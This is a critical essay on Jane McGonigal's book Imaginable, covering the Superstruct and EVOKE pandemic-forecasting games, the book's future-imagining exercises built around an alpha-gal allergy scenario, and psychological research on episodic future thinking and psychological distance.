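# Jane McGonigal's Imaginable: its methods, its evidence and its reception

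## The book and the pandemic games behind it

*Imaginable: How to See the Future Coming and Feel Ready for Anything* is a book by the American game designer Jane McGonigal about thinking ahead. Spiegel & Grau published it in March 2022. McGonigal holds a doctorate in performance studies from the University of California, Berkeley, and teaches a Stanford course called How to Think Like a Futurist. She had already written two books about games, *Reality Is Broken* and *SuperBetter*. Since about 2007 she has designed games at the Institute for the Future. The institute, a Californian non-profit that does research on possible futures, began in 1968 as an offshoot of the think tank RAND.

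In her introduction, McGonigal (2022) borrows the idea of "future shock" from the writer Alvin Toffler, who published a book with that title in 1970. People suffer future shock when changes they had thought impossible arrive and last, and their old ways of staying healthy, happy and successful stop working. She thinks the 2020s have been worse in this respect than the late 1960s. Better forecasting is only part of her remedy. Someone who only wants to be right has to wait for the most likely future to happen, and that future may be a catastrophe. She argues that it is better to imagine it early and then prepare for it or work to prevent it.

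McGonigal believes that people can train this ability, and she gives exercises that a reader can do alone. But much of her case rests on games. In 2008 and 2010 she asked thousands of people to imagine their lives about ten years ahead, amid disasters that by her account included a respiratory pandemic. When a real pandemic came, some of them wrote to her that they felt ready.

### How a social simulation runs

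McGonigal calls such a game a social simulation. Many people post what they would do in a shared scenario, as if they were on a social network of the future. A scenario is a short description of a possible future world, not a prediction, written so that a reader can imagine living in it. She designs the games to counter normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that the future will be like the present and to underestimate the chance of disruption.

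In *The Craft of Forecasting Our Possible Futures*, a 2022 interview in Behavioral Scientist, McGonigal said she starts by reading reports by epidemiologists, geopolitics specialists and other experts. She then picks one threat and writes it up like a video game script, in which the player wakes to a buzzing phone and an emergency alert from the government. She usually sets the story ten years ahead, because people who resist the thought of upheaval now will consider it at that distance. For detail, she collects signals of change, which are real present-day examples of something new that might become common.

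Players then join a private network that may look like Twitter, Facebook or Discord. McGonigal told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast Mindscape that they mostly post text, photos or videos about what they imagine themselves doing, and talk with others in the same position. They also take polls and answer direct questions, such as when they would break a two-week quarantine.

During a game, the organisers release updates that change the situation. In one update, the government refused to support people who had to isolate, and players responded by inventing a protest movement that demanded pay for carers. Updates may come every hour in a two-day game or every week in a ten-week game. McGonigal now favours ten-day games played for an hour a day, which give people time to get past their obvious ideas. She also appoints some players as "griefers", the gamers' word for players who spoil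 the game for others. They study the remedies that other players propose and work out how to block them or make them divisive.

A game of this kind produces thousands of small stories. Ten or twenty researchers may read them for recurring themes, measure how positive or negative the language is, compare survey answers from early and late in the game, and interview players who did something odd. McGonigal prefers this to a computer model of an epidemic because the model relies on assumptions about how people will behave. In 2020, people who tested positive still went to church, or to jobs they could not afford to miss.

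### Superstruct and EVOKE

The 2008 game was Superstruct. According to the Institute for the Future's *SUPERSTRUCT* (2008), the press release that announced it, the story takes place in 2019, when a supercomputer has calculated that humanity will die out within 23 years because of five "super-threats". One, Quarantine, is a pandemic of a respiratory disease called ReDS; the others concern hunger, energy, mass homelessness and a breakdown of trust in communications. Play began on 6 October and lasted six weeks. Players described their own lives in 2019, chose a threat, and worked with others on "superstructures", new ways for people to cooperate on a very large scale.

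Jamais Cascio, a futurist on the design team, said in io9's *Join a Mass Experiment in Futurist Speculation with the Game "Superstruct"* that the most popular threat so far was not the pandemic but Outlaw Planet, a world of scams, surveillance and data overload, which seemed to be the least depressing of the five. He also insisted that "we are not doing prediction". Accounts of the game's size differ. The Institute for the Future's archive page, *Explore the World of Superstruct*, gives more than 7,000 players, McGonigal told Carroll 8,000, and Behavioral Scientist reports nearly 10,000.

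The details of EVOKE, the 2010 game, are harder to establish. In *Jane McGonigal*, a 2022 episode of his podcast, Tim Ferriss asked McGonigal about a simulation with more than 20,000 players. She described a game set in 2020 that started with a respiratory pandemic from China. In the game, a group called Citizen X then spread conspiracy theories, and historic wildfires broke out on the American west coast.

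At the time, the World Bank (2010) described the game differently, as a ten-week "crash course in changing the world" from its training arm, the World Bank Institute. African universities had asked for a way to engage their students in real problems. The game was meant to teach young people, especially in Africa, to become social innovators, and it offered mentorships and scholarships as prizes. McGonigal told TechSmart, a South African technology site, that the story was based on the idea that Africa's problem-solvers would be leading the field in ten years' time.

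David Waddington (2013) reconstructed how EVOKE worked in *A Parallel World for the World Bank*, an independent case study. The game opened with a voice announcing, "This is not a simulation," and then listing eight real problems. Pandemic was one of them, but no week was devoted to it. The first week covered social innovation, and the next eight covered food, energy, water, money, women's empowerment, the resilience of cities, indigenous knowledge and crisis networking. The tenth dealt with what EVOKE itself might become. Each week players read an episode of a comic and accepted a mission in three parts. In the first week they read tips on innovation in Africa, followed a real social innovator online, and wrote about where they would be in 2020 when a call came to help with a food crisis in Tokyo, the only one of the three tasks that resembles a social simulation.

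Parts of McGonigal's later account have a basis. Robert Hawkins, the game's producer at the World Bank, mentioned a "Citizen X hack" in a comment in downes.ca's *The World Bank's First Foray Into Serious Gaming*. The hack was the story's explanation for a change to the leaderboard. A pandemic may well have come up in the week on crisis networking. But the story began with a rice shortage rather than a disease, so Superstruct deserves more weight as evidence about the pandemic games.

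The figure of 20,000 counts registrations rather than active players. The first part of the World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections* gives 19,324 registered players, of whom 4,693 were active and 223 earned a certificate. Mette Wichmand's doctoral thesis on the game, *Gaming for Good* (2016), cites a 2010 evaluation by Gaible and Dabla with slightly different numbers: 19,386 people registered, 6,618 completed at least one mission or quest, and 142 completed them all. According to the World Bank, Africans made up about 8 per cent of players. TechChange's *A look at World Bank's Urgent Evoke* (2011) gives a lower share, 400 of some 8,000 participants, or about 5 per cent.

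### Did the games anticipate 2020?

The predictions McGonigal attributes to the players are quite specific, and some are impressive. The most common reason they gave for breaking quarantine was religious worship, and religious services did become an early source of mass infection and of resistance to shutdowns. The Superstruct team sent out masks and asked players to wear them at work, at parties and on public transport. Players found the masks physically tiring and missed seeing faces, so McGonigal concluded that people who weren't used to wearing masks would struggle to start. Mothers asked who would look after the children if schools closed, and expected that they would be the ones to stop working. One player, who knew how doctors had dismissed long-lasting Lyme disease, predicted that the imaginary illness would have a long form too.

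These are predictions about behaviour and its consequences. The pandemic itself was a premise that the designers took from experts. McGonigal told Ferriss that one of the biggest influences on the choice of scenarios was a World Economic Forum report on global risks, for which leaders in business and government said what worried them most. "You don't have to be a genius", she said. Public health officials were expecting a pandemic, and plenty of other people had imagined one. The games' dates look uncanny because McGonigal usually sets scenarios about ten years ahead, so a game from 2008 or 2010 was more or less bound to be set in 2019 or 2020.

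A fair test would also count the other threats. Besides its pandemic, Superstruct had an extinction forecast and four other crises. In EVOKE's story, Nigeria had suffered a maize famine in 2017, Tokyo was down to its last month of rice, and floods had brought London to the edge of a cholera epidemic. None of that happened as described. When Ferriss asked which scenarios had not come true, McGonigal named supply chain disruption, which had come true, and the struggle over oil and gas, which she said had "sort of happened on and off". Cascio's view that these were premises for play and not predictions is reasonable, but it applies equally to the pandemic scenario, even though a pandemic did happen.

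The players' expectations about behaviour deserve more credit, but it is hard to say how much. Thousands of people posted for weeks, so some of their posts were sure to match later events. Scoring them properly would require a list of their predictions, drawn up before 2020, that included the failures. McGonigal offers examples instead, and she is inconsistent about where they come from. She told Carroll that the answer about worship dated from 2008, but told Ferriss that it came from the 2010 game.

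McGonigal acknowledges one large miss. The players expected misinformation and spent considerable time on it, but she cannot recall anyone suggesting that leaders would play down the danger in bad faith, or that many people would carry on as usual. The game's design probably contributed to this. She told Carroll that players "accepted the crisis aspect", which is unsurprising because they had volunteered to spend six weeks imagining a crisis. People inclined to dismiss a pandemic are unlikely to join a game about one. McGonigal thinks that with a thousand players or more, the answers begin to track what society at large would do. A larger group reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct the bias that comes from players choosing to join.

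In 2021 McGonigal interviewed 150 players in depth to find out whether they had done in 2020 what they had imagined doing, and she reports that in general they had. She tries to ask about values and needs, which she thinks people can predict in themselves. Most of us already know, for example, whether we would parachute out of a plane for fun a year from now. How well people predict their feelings is a separate question, which psychologists have studied closely. McGonigal also suggests another explanation for why players did what they had imagined, based on an earlier game. In 2007, World Without Oil gave about 1,200 players daily updates on an imagined oil crisis for 30 days. A milder crisis came the next year, and players reported doing the things they had pictured. She told Carroll that vividly imagining themselves taking an action may have primed players, making them more likely to take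 it.

If she is right about priming, we can infer little about people who never played from the agreement between what players said and what they later did. But that agreement would support her claim that the rehearsal itself changes people, which seems to matter more to her.

### Did the players cope better?

The first evidence came in letters from former players. In early January 2020, when few people outside China were paying attention to the outbreak, some wrote to McGonigal that they had been alert to pandemics ever since the game. Others wrote during the year that they felt less anxious and depressed than their friends and family. She attributes this to "prerecognition", her term for the sense of having seen something coming. She says the feeling is pleasant even in bad times and gets people past shock and denial sooner. She told Ferriss that she had spent two years studying how the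 participants "suffered less".

That may be true, but little of this evidence can establish it. A former player who panicked in March 2020 had no particular reason to write to a game designer. The interviews reach beyond the letter-writers, but 150 people are only about 0.5 per cent of those who registered for the two games, so the results depend heavily on how she chose them. People who volunteer to spend weeks imagining catastrophe may also have been unusually attentive to news of disease, or unusually calm about it, before they played. In 2021 the interviewees had to recall a game from more than a decade earlier and their own state of mind the year before, and they were talking to the game's designer. The comparison with friends and family is the players' own impression, and McGonigal describes no matching interviews with people who had not played.

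An outside firm, the Natoma Group, did evaluate EVOKE. The second part of the World Bank's *EVOKE Reflections* lists ten objectives the evaluators used to judge the game, such as learning about social innovation and planning social enterprises, but forecasting and coping with a crisis are not among them. The evaluators drew on 15 interviews and a survey with over 500 responses. They found strong effects on players' ideas about global and local problems, and weaker effects on self-confidence, the outcome closer to what McGonigal now claims. Hawkins later wrote that 60 per cent of sub-Saharan Africans reported a strong effect on "thinking big thoughts about the future", which is 21 of 35 people in the World Bank's table.

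Independent observers were less enthusiastic. TechChange found many of the players' reports vague enough to raise doubts about whether they had carried out their missions. Waddington cautiously endorsed the game as a teaching tool, but he thought most of the winning projects were poorly specified. He could find only a disused Facebook page and Twitter feed for one top prizewinner, a plan to renew the city of Buffalo. Barbara Freeman and Hawkins (2018) report a randomised evaluation in *Evoke*, but they studied a later programme of the same name for young people in Colombia.

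A better comparison group would have been the 12,768 people who, by Gaible and Dabla's count, registered for EVOKE but never completed a single mission or quest. They had also volunteered, and many of them presumably shared the interests that drew the others in. Asking them how they got through 2020, and comparing their answers with those of people who had played to the end, would have come closer to a test than interviewing players alone. It would not have settled the matter, because people who finish a ten-week game differ from those who drop out.

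## The book's exercises, step by step

McGonigal's exercises for a reader working alone start from a date about ten years away and end with something small to do this week. One of the book's scenarios, a mass outbreak of alpha-gal syndrome in 2035, suits most of them. The syndrome is a real allergy to alpha-gal, a sugar molecule found in most mammals. The bite of certain ticks, mainly the lone star tick in the United States, can cause it. People with the syndrome may fall ill hours after eating beef or pork, and some also react to gelatin, an animal product in many sweets, vitamins and drug capsules.

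### Ten years ahead

The reader begins by imagining waking up on a particular day ten years from now. In Fast Company's *This game designer predicted COVID 10 years ago. Here's what's coming next*, McGonigal tells people to choose a day of the week, then picture the room, whoever is with them and their own mood. They also work out what on that day's calendar might be causing the mood. According to a blogger's detailed notes on *Imaginable* (2023), readers warm up by imagining tomorrow morning and then a morning one year away. Afterwards they make a real entry in a digital calendar for the day ten years off, and they can invite somebody to it. McGonigal told Carroll that the event should be exciting, ideally something they can't do today.

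McGonigal chose ten years for several reasons. In her summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, she argues that a technology can spread across the world or a social movement can win in that time, so nobody can safely assume that life will stay the same. A long deadline also makes people feel they have plenty of time. She told Carroll that people think about what is feasible when they plan for next week, but about the best that could happen and what matters most to them when they plan for the next decade. People also have time to prepare for a threat that is ten years off. She treats the figure as a rough guide, and 2035 was thirteen years away when the book came out.

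### Signals and future forces

The next habit is to collect signals of change, at least one a week. McGonigal's examples in KQED's *Harnessing the Power of Future-forecasting to Help Invent a Better World* include a "No Drone Zone" sign in a park and a restaurant in Berkeley with no prices on its menu. The reader finds signals by typing "future of food", or the future of anything else, into a news search, perhaps adding a word such as "weird" or "experiment". She suggests doing this on Fridays and swapping finds with a friend, since people keep up the habit better in company. The reader asks what is driving each change and what the world would be like if it became common. McGonigal thinks the imagination has nothing to draw on without the stock of true details that this habit builds up over time.

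McGonigal gave Ferriss three signals for the alpha-gal scenario. She said that tick bites had already made 33 per cent of people in parts of the American Southeast sensitive to alpha-gal, that researchers had found disease-carrying ticks in all of New York City's public parks, and that ticks had turned up on Californian beaches, where people used to feel safe from them. However, the park and beach reports concern ticks in general. Lone star ticks live mostly in the eastern half of the country, so a tick on a Californian beach is poor evidence that this allergy is spreading.

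Signals are easier to understand for someone who knows which larger trends they might belong to. McGonigal uses the term "future forces" for long-term trends that have already been detected and are likely to disrupt many people's lives. In Samuel's (2022) interview, *How to future-proof your life from pandemics and other threats*, she compared these forces to hurricanes that people can see coming from far off. The outbreaks in Wuhan, then Italy, then New York were signals in early 2020, but most people saw each one as an isolated event. To learn what the forces are, she recommends reading the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Report every January. This is the same survey that influenced her games, and its 500 to 1,000 experts also rate how likely each risk is.

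The reader picks a few forces to follow for several years and searches for news of them once a month. McGonigal wants some of these forces to be uncomfortable, as the critic Cameron Kunzelman notes in Real Life's *How to Eat the Future*, because people tend to ignore changes that would upset their expectations. According to the blogger's notes, readers who find this distressing can think of one small thing they could do to help one person whom the force affects.

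McGonigal sees two trends behind the alpha-gal scenario. A warming climate increases tick populations, and new housing on the edge of forests brings people closer to the animals that carry ticks. She adds that people in many countries are eating more meat as they escape poverty, and she believes that frequent exposure makes sensitive people more sensitive. Eating more meat could matter only where the ticks live, because the allergy starts with a bite.

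### Turning facts upside down

Signals and forces show a reader changes that have already begun. For stranger possibilities, McGonigal offers an exercise called One Hundred Ways Anything Can Be Different in the Future. The reader picks a topic, lists up to a hundred things that are true of it today, the more obvious the better, and rewrites each one so that in ten years the opposite is true. For example, libraries that are quiet today become loud, and the minimum voting age disappears, so babies vote. The reader then types the reversed facts into a search engine and looks for real signals that make them more plausible.

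Someone doing the exercise on food might write that a neighbour's barbecue is harmless to people who don't eat at it. The reverse is a world in which grill smoke can put a passer-by in hospital, as in McGonigal's 2035, where airborne traces of meat set off dangerous reactions. The exercise produces a handful of odd premises, each with at least one piece of evidence, and the reader decides which to hope for and which to avoid.

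A saying at the Institute for the Future encourages this: "Any useful statement about the future should at first seem ridiculous." McGonigal's best case for it is a list of what governments did in 2020, when they closed borders, sent a billion children home from school and, in California, made it illegal to hug a grandmother. But most statements that seem ridiculous are wrong, and the search at the end of the exercise cannot show which ones, because the reader looks only for evidence for the reversed fact and the internet has a little evidence for almost anything. A useful extra step would be to search for signs that the original fact is holding up.

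### Writing the scenario

The reader then turns the premise and some real details into a short piece of writing. McGonigal begins her own scenarios at a concrete moment and addresses the reader as "you". Her scenario about a society without waste opens with "They took your garbage can away today." In *How to Make a Future Scenario as Immersive and Explorable as a Videogame*, she advises against the usual opening of professional futurists, "This is a world in which", followed by a list of technologies.

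The scenario ends with what McGonigal calls a moment of choice, where the reader must decide whether to help others adapt, join the resistance or try to reform the rules. She took this from video games, whose designers try to give players a decision within the first 30 seconds. She also includes at least one new source of pleasure in every scenario, even a grim one.

McGonigal told Ferriss to imagine waking up to find that some of his family, his employees or the students at a school have alpha-gal syndrome. In this scenario, one person in ten worldwide has it, and public notices headed "Meat is Everywhere" warn about hidden animal products. Emergency visits for severe allergic shock in the United States have risen from today's hundreds of thousands a year to tens of millions, and shops run out of EpiPens, which people use to inject themselves with adrenaline. Influencers sell long socks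 that go over the trousers to keep ticks out.

Kunzelman lists the five kinds of people whom McGonigal describes in this world:

- people who have the condition;
- people who are afraid of getting it;
- people who don't have it but live as if they did;
- people who commit themselves more strongly to "meat life";
- people who think the whole thing is a hoax.

Readers consider which group they would belong to. Kunzelman objects to sorting people by their reactions when their needs differ so much, but the list helps readers see that a disease can divide people who will never catch it. McGonigal also supplied the hoax theories. In one, makers of plant-based food invented the syndrome to raise their profits. In another, it is the work of a secret society of militant vegan feminists called The Alpha Gals.

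### Five minutes in 2035

The central exercise is a journal entry from inside the scenario. The reader sets a timer for five minutes and writes, preferably by hand and without stopping to edit, about the scenario's events as if they had already happened. McGonigal insists that readers write as themselves and not invent a character. The blogger's notes give four questions to help fill in the scene. Where am I, and who else is here? What is true now that wasn't true before? What do I want, and how will I get it? How do I feel?

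The reader then counts the details, scoring one point for each colour, sound, object, person, bodily sensation, emotion or spoken word. McGonigal told Carroll that if someone has only five, she gives them another five minutes and asks for 15.

Suppose the first attempt at an alpha-gal entry reads, "I found out that I have the allergy and I was upset." That contains one or two details. A second attempt might say that the clinic rang at 7.40, while it was still dark, and that the writer was standing in a blue dressing gown, holding a jar of gummy vitamins. Her sister was frying bacon, and the writer shouted at her to open the window. This version contains about nine details. It also raises practical questions that the first left out, such as whether the vitamins contain gelatin and whether the sisters can keep sharing a kitchen.

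McGonigal says it makes no difference whether an imagined truck is blue or red. She wants the future to feel like a memory, so that the reader will take it seriously and notice related news sooner. Whether vivid imagining has these effects is a question for psychologists. But each added detail makes events less likely to happen exactly as described, while making the scene more convincing to the person who wrote it. McGonigal told Ferriss that someone who has vividly imagined a future "will not underestimate the risk", but that person may well overestimate it, and counting the details would not reveal the error.

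### Hopes, fears and other people

Two further exercises guard against a one-sided picture of the future. McGonigal calls them positive imagination, which means picturing the futures a person wants, and shadow imagination, which means picturing the harms a person fears. She asks people to balance each with the other. For example, she is excited about brain implants that might cure severe depression, so she makes herself ask who could afford them and how an authoritarian government might misuse them. When the news is bad, she looks for some part of a future she wants. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, she noticed people across the border welcoming refugees and hoped that this might make later migrants more welcome too, though she acknowledged that racism played a part in the welcome.

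A computer science student at Oregon State University applied the pair to social media in a blog post, *Ready for the Future*. The student joined Facebook in 2010, hopeful about what it could do, and left in 2017 after struggling with depression and anxiety that the platforms had made worse. The student later wondered why nobody had been prepared for the harm. In the alpha-gal scenario, hopes are harder to come up with than fears. One hope that McGonigal mentioned to Ferriss is that people become so interested in avoiding tick bites that the outbreak never happens.

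Her other safeguard is hard empathy, which means understanding how a future would affect people whose lives are unlike one's own. She describes two ways of doing it. In the book, according to the blogger's notes, she tells readers to stay who they are and imagine the facts of their own lives changing, rather than imagine being someone else, because people guess badly at circumstances they have never known. Her example is a village in India where men form a human chain around young unmarried women to protect them. A New Yorker would imagine this as an everyday custom in New York and ask who is protecting whom.

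The other way, which she described to Carroll, is to listen. Someone who sees no need for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, might hear from a person who would use it to give up a second job and spend more time with their children. Listening seems the better method, since the information is firsthand, but a reader alone can't do it. McGonigal gives this as a reason for running scenarios in groups.

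Ferriss, whose mother has the meat allergy, described having to take her to an emergency room on a family trip to Japan because a dessert contained gelatin. A healthy reader doing the timed writing exercise would probably write about steak and not think of dessert.

### From the scenario to a small action

After exploring the scenario, the reader answers three questions: what people will need or want in that world, who will be especially useful there, and how the reader's strengths could help. According to the blogger's notes, the reader prepares for the third by listing their skills, areas of knowledge, communities and values. In 2035 a cook might rewrite a school's menus, and a patient teacher might show parents how to use an injector. McGonigal calls the result "learned helpfulness". She told KQED that people who see how they could help in the future realise they could start today.

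The actions she proposes for alpha-gal are small: learning to use an EpiPen, learning to check yourself for ticks, asking for a blood test that shows whether you are already sensitive, and perhaps eating less meat. The first two are good advice whatever happens by 2035, because people also go into shock from peanuts and bee stings, and ticks also carry Lyme disease. The case for the blood test is weaker, because many people who test positive never react to meat, so the result may worry a healthy person while giving them little useful information.

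By this point, a reader should have some of what McGonigal calls urgent optimism, the state of mind the book aims to produce. It has three parts. Mental flexibility means recognizing that anything can change, and readers build it by collecting signals and reversing facts. Realistic hope comes from balancing positive and shadow imagination. One of her techniques for this is to search the news for "solution to" followed by whatever is causing the worry. Future power is the sense that one's actions make a difference, and it grows with each small action the reader takes.

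To measure these, she has people choose a topic and rate three things from 1 to 10: how much it will change in ten years, whether they are mostly worried or mostly excited about it, and how much influence they have over it. A low rating shows which habit to practise, but she advises anyone who is wholly excited to read about the risks.

The book's longer version appears in Porchlight Books' *The Urgent Futures Questionnaire*. The reader picks a problem and a community, then rates from 1 to 10 how urgent the problem is, how many people in the community agree, how optimistic the reader is about improvement, and how much personal power the reader has over it. The reader then subtracts each of the last three ratings from the first to get scores for belonging, hope and power. A score above 2 is a sign of trouble. In McGonigal's example, ratings of 8, 5, 6 and 3 give scores of 3, 2 and 5. This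 person cares a great deal and has some hope, but feels rather alone and largely powerless.

Oddly, someone who rates a problem's urgency at 3 and their own power at 1 counts as feeling powerful, because the gap is only 2. McGonigal says that there are no good or bad scores and that members of a group can simply compare their ratings, which is the safer way to use them.

### The real allergy since the book

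Alpha-gal syndrome has become better known since 2022, but it is still far less common than in McGonigal's scenario. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that as many as 450,000 people in the United States may have it, or roughly one in 750, compared with one in ten people worldwide in her 2035. Her figure of 33 per cent is compatible with that estimate because it refers to sensitivity in parts of one region, not illness nationwide. But she cited no study for it when she spoke to Ferriss, and a listener could easily take it to mean that a third of Southerners will develop a meat allergy. The syndrome is dangerous to those who have it. In November 2025, University of Virginia researchers reported what they believe is the first documented death from it, of a New Jersey man who had eaten a hamburger.

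Conspiracy theories about alpha-gal syndrome are already circulating, and Life with Alpha-gal's *A viral myth, a real illness* (2025) rebuts a popular one, that the American government and Bill Gates created the syndrome to turn the population vegan. McGonigal predicted the vegan motive, but the hoax believers in her scenario deny that the illness exists, whereas people who believe this theory accept that it exists and blame a plot. A bioethics paper, "Beneficial Bloodsucking", argues that deliberately spreading the allergy could be ethically permissible because people would eat less red meat. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, attacks the paper in *Forced Meat Allergies*. Neither of McGonigal's invented plots involved anybody spreading the disease. She deserves some credit for predicting the rumours, but not much, since by 2022 anyone who had lived through Covid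 could expect a new disease to attract stories about Bill Gates.

### Where the procedure can break

A striking signal may not belong to any trend, and the habit of looking for signals makes this harder to notice. The Oregon State student had never heard of alpha-gal before listening to the book, and then saw two articles about it in major news outlets within a week. McGonigal would call that a success, because the student was picking up change faster. But people notice something more often once they have learned about it, even if nothing has changed. To tell a trend from a run of stories, the reader would need the same measurement repeated over several years. Even a rising count of diagnoses can mislead, since doctors who have heard of a disease test for it more.

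The larger gap, in the exercises as McGonigal presents them in extracts, summaries and interviews, is that readers never estimate for themselves how likely a scenario is, and she gives no rule for dropping one. She does write in her introduction that forecasts should be "highly plausible and likely", and the method includes experts' ratings of likelihood from the Global Risks Report. Her asteroid scenario includes a 5 per cent chance of impact, but that number is part of the story. Her ratings from 1 to 10 measure how people feel about a topic.

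This is partly deliberate. She told Ferriss that she has little interest in superforecasting, which aims to make predictions as accurate as possible, because she would rather prevent a bad future than predict it correctly. "There are no facts about the future", she writes in the text that Porchlight published. But people can estimate probabilities without claiming to know the future, and the estimates help them decide which of many possible disasters should get their limited time and money. She can reasonably reply that the odds hardly matter when the action is five minutes with a practice EpiPen, but they matter much more to someone who is thinking of moving house to escape wildfires.

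McGonigal does offer something close to a rule for that decision. In Welcome Party, a game at the back of the book, readers decide in advance how many days a year without power, or with badly polluted air, would make them leave home. Readers could do the same for any scenario. For example, someone worried about alpha-gal might write down today what national estimate would persuade them to change their diet, and in what year they will stop thinking about it if the estimate has hardly changed.

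## What research says about mental time travel and the future self

McGonigal's exercises depend on three psychological claims. She holds that vividly imagining a future makes it feel real and changes what people do. She also thinks that looking ten years ahead frees people to think about larger goals, and that people treat their future selves as strangers until they practise imagining them. Psychologists have tested versions of all three claims, though seldom with disasters or a ten-year horizon.

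### How the mind builds a future

Psychologists use the term "episodic future thinking" for imagining oneself in a specific future event, with its place, people and sensations. An example is picturing oneself in a stalled car, with brown water coming in under the door. They contrast this with semantic future thinking, which is general and abstract, such as knowing that floods will become more common.

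Imagining a future event and remembering a past one rely on the same core brain network, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, though imagining engages many parts of it more strongly. One influential explanation for this overlap, the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis, is that people store experiences as separable details and can recombine them into new scenes, for example by putting a face from one memory into a room from another. In *Patients with Hippocampal Amnesia Cannot Imagine New Experiences* (2007), Demis Hassabis and colleagues asked five people with damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming memories, to imagine scenes such as lying on a tropical beach. Most could produce only disconnected fragments, which supports a link between memory and imagination.

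McGonigal (2022) gives a similar account in *Mental time travel is a great decision-making tool*, an extract from the book. She writes that the hippocampus searches a person's memories for material, so people who have collected signals of change will imagine more interesting futures. That is a reasonable inference from the research. But she told Samuel that abstract thinking about the future is the kind driven mostly by the hippocampus, and the amnesia studies suggest nearly the reverse. She also says that imagining the future activates 11 brain regions and remembering the past only six of them, but even if that count is right, it isn't evidence that the exercises work.

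### From imagining to behaviour

The largest body of evidence concerns delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Researchers measure it with a series of choices, such as $50 today or $100 in six months. In *Episodic Future Thinking Reduces Reward Delay Discounting* (2010), Jan Peters and Christian Büchel reminded volunteers of events they had planned for around the date of the later reward, such as a holiday or a party. People were more willing to wait when they had such an event in mind.

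Many other researchers have replicated the result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Episodic Future Thinking on Delay Discounting* (Jun-Yan Ye and colleagues, 2022) found a moderate average effect across experiments, which was stronger when people imagined pleasant events. Many of McGonigal's scenarios are unpleasant, and experiments with unpleasant events have had mixed results. In some of them, people became less patient.

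Choosing patiently in a laboratory may not lead to healthier habits either. Leonard Epstein and colleagues (2022) gave adults with prediabetes six months of training in episodic future thinking, on top of a weight-loss programme. The training reduced their delay discounting, but they lost no more weight than people who followed the programme without it.

The evidence is better for single decisions. For *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter gave Arizona homeowners the same information about cable television and asked some of them to imagine using it. Nearly half of those asked to imagine it later subscribed, against about a fifth of the others. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) reports that people are more likely to choose an option after imagining it.

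These results fit McGonigal's suggestion that her players did what they had pictured because picturing it had primed them. They also show a danger in the technique, since the homeowners would presumably have responded just as well to a worse product. *Imagine Before You Decide* warns policymakers that imagining one option could make them more likely to choose it, and says it is still unclear what happens when people imagine several. McGonigal's advice to balance hopes with fears is sensible, but it needs a test in which people imagine more than one possibility.

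### The five-minute claim

McGonigal told Ferriss that the book describes a study in which five minutes of vivid imagination was enough to overcome normalcy bias. She didn't name the study in the interview. Two experiments come close to her description, though neither is a certain match.

Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues studied risk perception during the pandemic in *Pairing facts with imagined consequences improves pandemic-related risk perception* (2021). They first asked about 300 Americans to judge the local risk of 15 everyday activities. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the answers generally did not match local statistics but did correlate with how closely people followed public health guidance. In a second study, 735 people did a short imagination exercise, which for some involved a Covid scenario. They then estimated the chance of meeting an infected person locally, and the researchers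 told them the real figure.

People changed their minds most when the real figure surprised them, and imagining a Covid scenario beforehand strengthened this effect. The changes were still there one to three weeks later. If this is the study McGonigal meant, it supports less than she claims, because imagining the scenario helped people learn from a real figure, and her five-minute journal exercise does not provide one.

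The other candidate is a study of 93 college students in Taiwan, who read about floods and other climate-related events on the island. According to Scientific American's *Visualizing Specific Impacts of Climate Change Could Change Behavior*, those who also imagined the effects on particular people or places were more likely to act in environmentally friendly ways, apparently because they saw the dangers as more likely.

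Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, looked for a similar effect on perceived risk and found none. One group imagined personally living through floods and extreme temperatures, while another thought about the same events in general terms. The two groups rated the risks about equally. Bø and Wolff had also found no difference in an earlier experiment with 277 people, which used terrorist attacks as the threat. They suspected that terrorism was already so vivid that imagining it added nothing, and they chose flooding for the later experiment partly because people find it harder to picture in their own lives.

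The disagreement may stem from what the researchers measured. Bø and Wolff criticise the Taiwanese team for asking only how probable the events were, since people judging a risk rely heavily on how bad it would be. People can also act without changing their view of the risk. *Episodic simulation exercises evoke affect and motivate pro-environmental behavior*, a test of guided imagining about climate change, supports the idea that such exercises can work through emotion. Five minutes of imagining may well move someone to act, but the evidence does not show that it reliably corrects their underestimate of a risk.

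### What ten years of distance does

McGonigal tells people to look ten years ahead partly because distance relaxes them. She told KQED that we set higher goals for our future selves because nothing has yet got in their way. Psychologists explain this with construal level theory, which concerns psychological distance, or how remote an event feels. An event can feel remote because it is far away in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or is hypothetical. According to the theory, people think about remote events more abstractly, so they give more weight to why they would do something and less to how.

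Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope tested how timing affects choices in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future Decisions* (1998). When students chose between an easy but dull assignment and a difficult but interesting one, they leaned towards the easy one if the work was due soon and the interesting one if it was due weeks later. This is very close to what McGonigal describes. Later experiments found that people's values predicted their plans for the distant future better than their plans for the near future.

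However, the theory may be weaker than it looked. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2015) combined more than a hundred papers in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* and found medium-sized effects. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data to allow for journals' preference for positive results, and concluded that the published literature had substantially overestimated both the size of the effects and the evidence for them. The theory also does not specify ten years, and the students' "distant" future was later in the same term.

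Two parts of the method are also in tension. If distance helps because it makes people think abstractly, then imagining details such as blue dressing gowns and frying bacon should undo some of the benefit. Distant events are also harder to imagine vividly. Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn't Into the Future* describes an experiment in which people valued future outcomes less when they could imagine them less concretely, and recommends deliberate imagining as a remedy. McGonigal could reasonably answer that her readers do the two things in turn, first choosing a distant goal and then imagining it in detail. But a goal such as writing a novel is easy to choose at ten years' distance because people lose sight of the obstacles, which they face again when they take the small action she asks for this week.

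### The future self as a stranger

McGonigal wrote in Slate's *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About the Future* (2017) that "our future selves are strangers to us" and called this "a neurological fact". The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, is more active when people think about themselves than when they think about others. She wrote that it becomes less active the further ahead people imagine their own lives. The more than 100 brain-imaging studies she mentioned concern the general difference between self and others, and far fewer studies have looked at future selves.

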